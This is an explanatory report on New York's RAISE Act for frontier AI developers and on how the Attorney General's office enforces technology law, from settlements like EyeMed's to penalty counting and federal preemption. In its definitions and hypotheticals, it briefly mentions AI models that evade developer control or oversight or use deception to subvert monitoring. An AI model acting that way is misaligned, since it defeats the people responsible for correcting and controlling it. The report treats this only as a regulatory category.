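# The New York Attorney General's technology enforcement and the RAISE Act

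## Who is the New York Attorney General, and how does the office bring a technology case?

The Attorney General of New York is the state's chief legal officer and heads its Department of Law. The office's lawyers defend the state against lawsuits and sue businesses on the public's behalf for fraud and other breaches of state law. They have pursued technology companies for years over stolen customer data, misleading privacy promises and the effects of social media on young people.

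The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, to disclose how they manage safety and to report serious incidents. The Attorney General will be able to seek penalties in court from the largest developers that fail to comply. Nobody has enforced the Act yet, so the best available guide to how the office might enforce it is the way it already handles technology companies.

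### An official the governor does not appoint

New Yorkers elect their Attorney General at the same general election as the governor and for the same four-year term, but in a separate contest, under the state constitution's *Comptroller and attorney-general, election, qualifications and duties* (New York State Senate, 2014). On 3 November 2026 voters re-elected both incumbents, Attorney General Letitia James and Governor Kathy Hochul, who are Democrats. James, first elected in 2018, won a third term against Saritha Komatireddy, a Republican and former federal prosecutor. She led by 60.2% to 39.8% with 86% of votes counted, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026). Hochul defeated Bruce Blakeman, according to WXXI News' *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026). James's new term begins on the day the RAISE Act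 takes effect.

The separate election matters because the Act divides the work between two parts of the state government. Developers will register with and report to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office under the governor inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the agency that regulates banks and insurers. The Attorney General, who answers to the voters, has the power to sue for the Act's large penalties.

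The governor has a say in some of the Attorney General's work. Section 63 of the Executive Law, reproduced in full in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), lists the office's powers. The Attorney General needs the governor's approval for an inquiry into "public peace, public safety and public justice" under subdivision 8, but not to use the fraud power in subdivision 12, which is used throughout the technology cases. For now the two officials seem to agree about AI, since James joined Hochul at a press conference on the RAISE Act on 21 September 2026.

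### Which lawyers take technology cases

The office has more than 1,800 employees, over 700 of them attorneys, according to its recruitment profile on Idealist, a jobs site. Most employees do not work on technology cases, which the Economic Justice Division handles, mainly through its Bureau of Internet and Technology.

The New York Attorney General's *Assistant Attorneys General* (2025), a recruitment notice for the bureau, says the bureau enforces New York's privacy, data security, breach notification and online consumer protection laws. Its examples of the bureau's work include social media harms to young people, data breaches, false online endorsements, gambling and speculative tickets. It also cites lawsuits against TikTok, over its public statements about the platform's safety, and against the insurers Allstate and National General, over data breaches. The bureau's attorneys investigate,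 negotiate settlements, go to court and help draft legislation.

On 17 November 2026 James announced a new unit in the division, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit will work closely with the bureau, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

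### The laws behind the cases

These lawyers rely on four bodies of law. Executive Law 63(12), which dates from 1956 (Allen and Vacco, 2024, *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*), lets the Attorney General sue any business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. General Business Law 349 prohibits deceptive practices against consumers and, since the Legislature widened it in 2025, unfair and abusive ones. The SHIELD Act of 2019 requires companies to keep reasonable safeguards around New Yorkers' private data and broadened their duty to give notice of a breach. The fourth is a recent and growing group of AI-specific statutes that covers chatbots, synthetic performers in advertising and, from January, frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

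The office can also look to federal law. When it asked AI workers for tips in September 2026, it cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

The laws overlap, and the office often uses several against the same conduct. Its case against EyeMed Vision Care, which administers vision benefits, is an example, and it also shows each stage of an investigation that ends in a settlement.

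### From breach notice to subpoena

On 24 June 2020 an attacker logged in to an EyeMed email account that clients used to send in enrolment data. According to the New York Attorney General's settlement with the company, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the attacker had access for about a week and could read messages going back six years, some of which contained Social Security numbers and medical diagnoses. EyeMed noticed on 1 July, when the attacker used the account to send about 2,000 phishing emails to clients, and it cut off access that day. After a forensic investigation and a review of the mailbox, the company began notifying regulators and the people affected on 28 September. The breach exposed the data of about 2.1 million people, 98,632 of them New Yorkers.

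The office can learn of a possible case from a company's own notice, a consumer complaint or an insider's tip. On 17 September 2026 James urged workers who know of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The office runs a confidential online portal for such complaints.

RAISE Act cases will probably start a little differently. Developers will send their incident reports to DIGIT, which may pass them to other authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The public will also be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT. Unless DIGIT forwards a report quickly, the Attorney General may first hear about an incident from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

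Once the office has a lead, it investigates. Section 63(12) authorises the Attorney General to take proof, determine the relevant facts and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The office can issue a subpoena without a judge's permission, though a company can ask a court to quash it. Section 63 also lets the Attorney General prosecute perjury (lying under oath) committed in an investigation.

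In the EyeMed matter, the investigators found four weaknesses: no multifactor authentication on the account, a weak password rule, poor logging, and years of old messages that the company could have moved somewhere safer. They noted that EyeMed already required multifactor authentication for its VPN and longer passwords for administrators, so it knew the value of both. They also quoted the privacy policy in which EyeMed told customers that it followed generally accepted industry standards.

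The office concluded from those facts that EyeMed had violated the SHIELD Act's safeguards rule, section 349 and section 63(12). The assurance does not specify which facts support which violation. It is most naturally read as treating the weak security as a breach of the safeguards rule, the privacy policy as deceptive under section 349, and the whole as repeated illegality under section 63(12). An AI developer that publishes a safety framework and then departs from it could similarly face one claim for breaking the duty and another for the misleading statement, although no court has considered this under the RAISE Act.

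### Settling with an assurance of discontinuance

At this point the office and the company's lawyers negotiate. If they agree, they usually sign an assurance of discontinuance, a written settlement that the Attorney General accepts under section 63(15) in place of a lawsuit. No judge has to approve it, and the company does not have to admit anything. EyeMed, for example, neither admitted nor denied the findings.

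EyeMed agreed to pay the state $600,000 within 45 days, or about $6 for each New Yorker whose data the breach exposed. It had to maintain a written security programme and review it every year, use multifactor authentication for all administrative and remote access, keep network logs for at least a year and delete personal information it no longer had a reason to hold. A company officer had to certify compliance in writing within 60 days and then annually for three years. The terms also bind any successor, including a buyer of the business.

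If a company breaks an assurance, section 63(15) makes evidence of the breach prima facie proof that the company violated the underlying law. That proof establishes the violation unless the company rebuts it. For example, EyeMed promised to keep its logs for a year. If it had deleted them sooner, the office could have sued and shown that EyeMed broke its promise, without first persuading a judge that a reasonable company keeps logs that long. EyeMed would then have had to rebut that proof.

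The limits on the assurance mostly protect EyeMed. Its lawyers secured a clause stating that the assurance is not evidence of wrongdoing and that the parties do not intend third parties to use it in other proceedings. Customers kept whatever right they had to sue on their own. But the office could void the deal if it later found that EyeMed or its counsel had made a material misrepresentation, and EyeMed could not then argue that the deadline to sue had passed since the signing.

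Section 63(15) applies wherever the Attorney General can bring a civil action to enforce a state law. That wording looks broad enough to cover the RAISE Act, so a first case against an AI developer could well end in an assurance without going to court. The assurance's most useful terms might be ongoing obligations, such as a yearly certificate from a senior officer that the company is following its own published safety framework.

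### Going to court

If the talks fail, the office can sue. Under section 63(12), the Attorney General can apply to the state Supreme Court, New York's main trial court, on as little as five days' notice. The office can still issue subpoenas after the suit begins.

Under subdivision 18 of section 63, the Attorney General is not considered to control other state agencies' documents in a civil enforcement action. An AI developer that wanted DIGIT's internal papers for its defence would therefore probably have to seek them from DFS rather than from the Attorney General.

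A lawsuit takes longer than a settlement, and the office can lose. If it wins, it gets a court judgment, and a company that disobeys the court's order risks contempt, with fines until it complies. By contrast, a company that breaks an assurance faces a new lawsuit in which the office starts with an advantage. Parties can also settle after a suit begins and ask the judge to enter their agreement as a judgment, which gives the negotiated terms the force of a court order.

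### What a court can order

An injunction is an order to stop doing something or, sometimes, to start. The other common remedies are monetary and differ in how a court calculates the amount and who receives it.

Suppose a company uses a false claim to sell a $20 security app to 10,000 New Yorkers, and makes a $120,000 profit on $200,000 of sales.

- Restitution returns to the buyers what they lost, here up to $200,000.
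- Disgorgement takes away what the company gained, here $120,000, whether or not anyone can identify the victims.
- A civil penalty is a punishment that the company pays to the state, and it depends on the number of violations rather than on loss or profit. At $500 a violation, if the court counted each sale separately, it would come to $5 million.

One consumer article of the General Business Law, published on the New York State Senate site, lets the Attorney General seek an injunction, restitution for anyone entitled to it, and a penalty of $500 for each violation, payable to the state.

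The remedies available depend on the law the office sues under. The text of section 63(12) provides for injunctions, restitution and damages, but it does not mention civil penalties or disgorgement. The office has to seek penalties under another statute, which is probably one reason it combines several laws in a case. Whether it can obtain disgorgement depends on how courts have read the section. Section 63 also bars state officials from settling on terms that let them control how the settlement money is spent, with exceptions that include payments to identifiable victims.

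These distinctions affect what the office could get from an AI developer. A company that reports a dangerous incident three days late has broken the law, but it may not have taken money from anyone, and any profit from the delay would be hard to measure. Restitution and disgorgement would then yield little. The RAISE Act sets its own civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review. In such a case, those penalties would probably be the main financial threat.

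### How the RAISE Act reached this point

Until 1 January the office can act against a frontier developer only under its older laws. The Act has also changed since the Legislature passed it, so descriptions from before April 2026 can be out of date. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the Legislature will revise it through a second law, called a chapter amendment, and Hochul did so here.

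- June 2025: the Legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- December 2025: Hochul signs it, as noted in the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment (S8828/A9449), which produces the version that will take effect.
- November 2026: DFS opens the portal where large frontier developers register. It has told them to do so by 1 January.
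- 17 November 2026: James announces the ASSET Unit, as covered in StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).
- 1 January 2027: the Act takes effect.

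## What does the RAISE Act require, and which duties fall to which state office?

The RAISE Act is mostly a disclosure law and does not set a minimum level of safety for models. The version Governor Hochul first signed, in December 2025, came closer to doing so.

### Who has to comply

The final text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S8828, distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A lab that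 belongs to a big technology company therefore counts its parent's revenue.

The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a California company with New York customers probably falls within it. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

### What every frontier developer must do

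A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer can include this information in a system card, the longer technical document that many labs already publish with a new model.

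Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, generally within 72 hours. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice is outside the definition, even if the harm is serious.

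### What large frontier developers must add

The main extra duty is to write and publish a frontier AI framework describing in detail how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten subjects for it to cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the mitigations the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally.

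The developer must also comply with its framework. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating conduct, but the developer decides what to promise. If a framework commits a company to hold back any model that can help build a biological weapon until outside testers approve the safeguards, releasing such a model without that approval would break the law. If the framework commits the company only to consider the test results, the same release probably would not.

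A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act does not require advance notice, so a company could loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version and publish its reasons a few weeks later. No court has decided whether an unpublished change would be part of the framework in force.

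Large developers' transparency reports must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. Any developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

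The transparency report does not cover a model that a lab uses only in-house, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For those models, a large developer must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or ownership of the model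 changes.

Large developers also pay the cost of administering the Act, which DFS divides among them in "pro rata shares". The Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

### How the final text differs from the one signed in December

The chapter amendment repealed all of the December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and replaced it with a new article.

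| | December 2025 text (S6953-B) | March 2026 replacement (S8828) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | All frontier developers, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
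| Duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" | Yes, before deployment | No, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | The Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT, which may pass them to the Attorney General |
| Access to unredacted documents | The Attorney General and the Division, on request, except where federal law requires redaction | No right of access in the Act |
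| Maximum penalties | $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus injunctions | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; DIGIT can also fine $1,000 a day for disclosure statement failures |

The change in coverage matters most for a lab with large investment and low revenue. Under the December text, a start-up that had spent $300 million on computing and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty in the law. Under the final text, it would owe only the basic duties, and the Act's penalty section would not apply to it because that section covers only large frontier developers.

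The replacement also omits some smaller provisions of the December text. That text covered certain models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and treated some in-house use as deployment. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The replacement is stricter in other respects. It covers smaller frontier developers and adds the quarterly summaries, registration and an office that can write rules. The December text prohibited only "knowingly" false or misleading statements. The final text drops "knowingly", so developers must rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

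### Why the governor asked for changes

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that the Legislature pass amendments they had already agreed on, which brought the Act closer to California's law.

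California had recently adopted a frontier AI law, SB 53. In her signing statement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul said that building on that law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it.

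The two explanations are hard to separate because the industry also wanted alignment with California. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed it on the day of the signing as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". After the agreed changes, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

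When Hochul signed the bill, outsiders could not tell how much of it would survive. DLA Piper (2025) expected the ban on risky deployments to be dropped but was unsure whether the safeguards duty would remain. It considered that duty a notable step beyond any other state's law for AI developers, and added that the state would have to define "appropriate" safeguards and "unreasonable" risks.

That objection was fair, because a judge would have had little precedent for deciding how much risk of a mass-casualty event is too much. But removing both provisions weakened the Act considerably. The December text would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model. Under the final Act, a company probably breaks no rules if it documents a serious risk, reports it honestly, follows a permissive framework and releases the model anyway.

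The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept some of the provisions that set New York apart. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Attorney General kept the power to sue, though for much smaller sums. Bores said at the signing that the law goes beyond California's SB 53 "in significant ways", and the registration system and rulemaking power support his claim.

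Read literally, the stricter December text was in force for about a week before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about 19 March 2026. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March.

### What DIGIT does and what the Attorney General does

The Act refers only to "an office" within DFS. Hochul named it DIGIT in January 2026, when she proposed widening its role to oversee the state's AI regulations generally, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026).

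DIGIT receives the incident reports, quarterly summaries and disclosure statements. It must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can adopt rules to implement the Act and can accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. A developer using the federal standard would still have to send DIGIT a copy of each report. From January 2028, DIGIT must also report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the Act that it recommends.

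DIGIT has little power of its own to punish companies. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one, and it can recover unpaid assessments. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. The provision also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, so a company could dispute its meaning.

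The Attorney General can seek the bigger penalties by suing a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. A disclosure statement is arguably one of the documents a developer must send, so a company that refused to register might face enforcement by both offices. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

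One sentence of the Act links the two offices. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and it "shall consider" passing them to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". DIGIT must therefore consider a referral but does not have to make one. The Act sets no deadline for the decision and does not require DIGIT to explain it.

### What the division gains and loses

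One advantage of this arrangement is that an office that reads every filing can compare a developer's summaries from quarter to quarter and notice when the developer's account of a risk changes. The Attorney General's lawyers would be less likely to do that because they work case by case. Developers might also be more candid with an office that cannot itself seek million-dollar penalties, although that depends on how often DIGIT refers reports to the Attorney General.

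DFS also brings some useful experience. The law firm Jones Walker cites DFS's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and contrasts it with the Office of Emergency Services, which California chose. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports securely. But DFS built its reputation through enforcement against companies it licenses. The Act gives DIGIT no power to refuse or revoke a developer's registration, inspect its premises or demand its internal records, so that experience may not carry over well.

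The biggest loss is that DIGIT holds the evidence but only the Attorney General can sue. Suppose a developer's transparency report states that tests found no sign of a new model evading oversight, but its next confidential summary to DIGIT describes in-house tests, from before the release, in which the model did evade oversight. The public report may then be a false statement, for which the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But only DIGIT has both documents. If its staff treat the discrepancy as a technical matter to raise with the company, or take six months to decide, the Attorney General may never know that there was a case.

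Under the December text, the Attorney General would have received incident reports directly and could have asked for the unredacted safety protocol. DIGIT could get incident reports to the Attorney General without new legislation by routinely forwarding every one it receives from a large developer.

### Rules so far, and proposals to go further

DIGIT does not appear to have adopted any regulations as of early December 2026, so developers are working from the statute and DFS guidance. Under that guidance, internal-use summaries are due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If the first summary covers January to March 2027, it will be due by 30 April.

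The Act also lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident or a duty to send it the frameworks directly. Hochul has suggested going well beyond reporting, saying in September that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would probably need a new law, because DIGIT's rulemaking power covers implementing the existing duties and adding disclosures.

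The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, which will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It could judge whether a framework is sensible, but would struggle to find out whether a company follows it.

On 15 May 2026, Gounardes introduced S10373, a bill that addresses that problem. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Internet and Technology (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill would require each large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier every year to report on whether the company complied with its framework, where the framework is too vague to check, whether the company's redactions were proper, and whether its statements to the public or the state conflict with the verifier's findings.

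The verifier would have access to unredacted documents and everything the developer had sent DIGIT, so it could catch any mismatch between a public report and a confidential summary. It would publish a summary of its findings within 60 days. DIGIT and the Attorney General could inspect the full report on request, which would restore part of the access the Attorney General lost in the March amendment. A developer that failed to comply would face the Act's existing penalties.

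The weak point is the verifier's independence, because the developer would choose and pay the verifier. The bill would prohibit payment that depends on the result and bar verifiers with a financial stake in the developer. DIGIT would have until 1 July 2028 to write accreditation rules, and from 2029 developers could use only accredited verifiers. Until then, a developer could hire any firm that met the financial conditions, whatever its expertise. New York could study Illinois's requirement for independent audits, which has already been enacted and starts in January 2027. If S10373 does not pass before the Legislature's two-year session closes at the end of 2026, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

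## What can the Attorney General sue for under the RAISE Act?

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer on four grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and departing from its own frontier AI framework. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists these grounds and allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. No court has interpreted the section, so any prediction of how a case would go is an inference from its wording.

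In every case, the Attorney General would have to show that the company is a large frontier developer and that the model has a link to New York. A company that has registered with DIGIT would struggle to deny the first point. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

None of the grounds requires proof of harm. The section lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm from an incident, but that argument would mostly affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. People who are harmed cannot sue under the Act.

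### Missing or inadequate documents

The easiest case to prove is a failure to publish a required document. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases the model, so a dated copy of its website and the release announcement might be enough evidence. The Attorney General can sue on the same ground over documents that developers must send to DIGIT, such as the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but would probably need DIGIT's help to learn that one was missing.

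Section 1427 requires a "compliant" document, so a framework that omitted one of the ten required subjects would probably break the law. A thin framework is harder to judge because the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, but the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. A company that wrote two vague paragraphs on protecting its model weights could argue that it had complied.

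A developer could also argue that the document was never due. It needs a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and its own framework must explain how it decides when a model has changed that much. A company that set a high threshold could cite it if the office asked why a major upgrade came without a report. Similarly, the quarterly summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter could claim that it had nothing to send. But its framework must describe how it assesses that risk, so it might then face a claim for ignoring the framework.

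The Act permits only redactions that are "necessary" for purposes such as protecting trade secrets, and the office could hardly show that a redaction was unnecessary without reading the redacted text. Section 1427 gives the office no right to see the full document, but the developer has to keep the full version, so the office could subpoena it under its older powers.

### False or misleading statements

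New York General Business Law Section 1421 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and about how the developer manages that risk. For a large frontier developer, the ban also covers such statements about whether the company has implemented or complied with its framework.

The Attorney General would have to prove that the company made the statement, that it concerned one of those subjects, and that it was materially false or misleading. The Act does not define "materially". In other areas of law the word usually means important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision, but it is unclear whether the relevant person here would be a customer, an investor or a regulator.

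The statement can appear anywhere, including a blog post, an interview or a confidential summary sent to DIGIT. The December text covered only statements in or about the required documents, but it also prohibited misleading omissions, which the final version does not mention. If a company left a bad test result out of a report, the Attorney General would have to argue that the omission made the rest of the report misleading.

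The ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk, so a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would not violate it. The Attorney General would have to sue under the state's consumer protection laws instead.

The main defence will probably be the exemption for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which requires both conditions. Suppose a lab announces that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, and outside researchers later extract dangerous instructions from it. The false statement would be exempt if the lab used a sound test and its staff believed the result. If they believed the result of a test that any specialist would have dismissed, the exemption would not apply, because the statement was made in good faith but was not reasonable. An internal memo warning that the test was flawed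 would make both conditions hard to establish.

The Act does not specify who must prove the exemption. Courts often require the party relying on an exemption to prove it, which would help the Attorney General because the developer holds most of the evidence. It is also unclear whose good faith counts if the communications team believed a claim that the safety team doubted.

### Unreported incidents

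The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
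- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Attorney General would have to prove that the event fits one of these descriptions, that the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that it did, and that the developer did not report it as the Act requires. A late report is probably a violation too, because section 1427 refers to reporting "as required by" section 1422, which sets the deadline.

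These definitions exclude some events that most people would consider serious. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that a few states have filed or are considering cases, generally under consumer protection law, over AI agents that unexpectedly intruded into other organisations' websites. In New York, a developer would have to report an intrusion that caused no physical injury only if it involved harm from a catastrophic risk or the kind of deception on the list.

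Deception would probably be the hardest kind of incident to litigate. A developer could argue that the behaviour occurred in a test designed to produce it, or that it did not materially increase the risk. Both sides would need experts to interpret the model's behaviour, and those experts might well disagree.

### Departures from the framework

To sue a company for failing to follow its own framework, the Attorney General would have to identify the version in force at the time, a commitment in it, and conduct that broke the commitment. The office would not have to prove that the departure was material or deliberate. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a company whose staff honestly misread the framework would still be in breach, although a court could consider the mistake when setting the penalty.

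The parties would probably argue mostly about wording. For example, a developer that skipped a specified test could claim that another test was equivalent. Because the Attorney General can enforce every precise promise, the Act gives companies a reason to promise less.

However, a company that argues in its defense that its framework committed it to nothing specific may be admitting that the framework does not describe its practices "in detail", as section 1421 requires. The Attorney General could plead both claims, since the defense to one may help prove the other.

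### Who escapes, and what a court cannot order

Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but section 1427 does not apply to them. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law but owe nothing under that section. Davis Polk noted the same gap for false statements.

The final section also omits the injunction in the December text and provides only for a civil penalty. The office could make a company pay for skipping a safety test, but it could not use section 1427 to make the company run the test or withdraw the model in the meantime. Section 1424 preserves remedies under existing law, so the office may be able to use Executive Law 63(12) to seek an injunction, and possibly to reach smaller developers.

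### How many violations are there in three skipped tests?

The Act does not define "violation", even though the maximum penalty depends on how many there are. If a developer's framework promises that outside specialists will test every new frontier model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and the developer releases three models in 2027 without the test, the Act does not specify how many violations that would be.

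The company would argue that dropping the test was one decision and therefore one failure to comply with its framework. The Attorney General would argue that the promise applied to each model, so the company broke it three times. The total would rise further if each model's transparency report also falsely claimed that the test had taken place.

| How a court might count | Maximum under the final Act | Maximum under the December 2025 caps |
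|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $10 million |
| Three skipped tests | $1m + $3m + $3m = $7 million | $10m + $30m + $30m = $70 million |
| Three skipped tests and three false reports | $1m + (5 × $3m) = $16 million | $10m + (5 × $30m) = $160 million |

Three releases on three dates look more like three violations than one, especially as the Act sets a cap "per subsequent violation", which implies that violations add up. The company's argument would be stronger if it had released three versions of one model on the same day.

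A company might also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows an earlier court finding. All three skipped tests would then be first violations, with a total maximum penalty of $3 million. The act's text does not settle this question.

Leaving a framework off the website for 100 days is probably one violation rather than 100, because the Legislature set a daily penalty for disclosure statement failures but included none in section 1427.

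All these figures are upper limits, and the Act lists no factors for judging severity. Even $7 million is only 1.4% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The number of violations may matter most in settlement talks, where the office could use the higher total to press for ongoing obligations.

### Does the model have to be in New York?

Under section 1425, the model must have a link to New York, but the incident and the company's headquarters need not. If a California lab sells a chatbot to New Yorkers and the model behind it causes a disaster in Texas, the lab would probably have to report the disaster to DIGIT.

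A model that a lab uses only inside its California offices is a harder case. The company could argue that nobody developed, deployed or operated the model in New York, so the duty to send internal-use summaries would not cover it. The office would want to know whether any employees used the model from New York or any of the computing took place there. This limit could matter a good deal because such models can be the newest and least tested.

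A company could also object that New York is unconstitutionally regulating business conducted in other states. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, even though the law mostly affected farms elsewhere.

### The federal executive order

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws count as "onerous". An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the Justice Department's team has to persuade a court. StateScoop nonetheless described the order as a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

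Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2026), in *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, doubted that federal agencies could displace state AI laws without new legislation, because the agencies have little clear authority over AI. They noted that the order named only Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in automated decisions, and that a leaked draft had mentioned California's frontier law but the final version did not.

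Colorado's law drew lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The state replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court ruled. This left no precedent against New York, but it showed that a state may back down without losing in court.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed policy statement with a different theory, under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. That theory fits the RAISE Act poorly for now, because there is no federal reporting scheme for frontier developers that the Act could conflict with. As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over the RAISE Act. In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are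 forging* (2026) found that other states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Preemption in Congress

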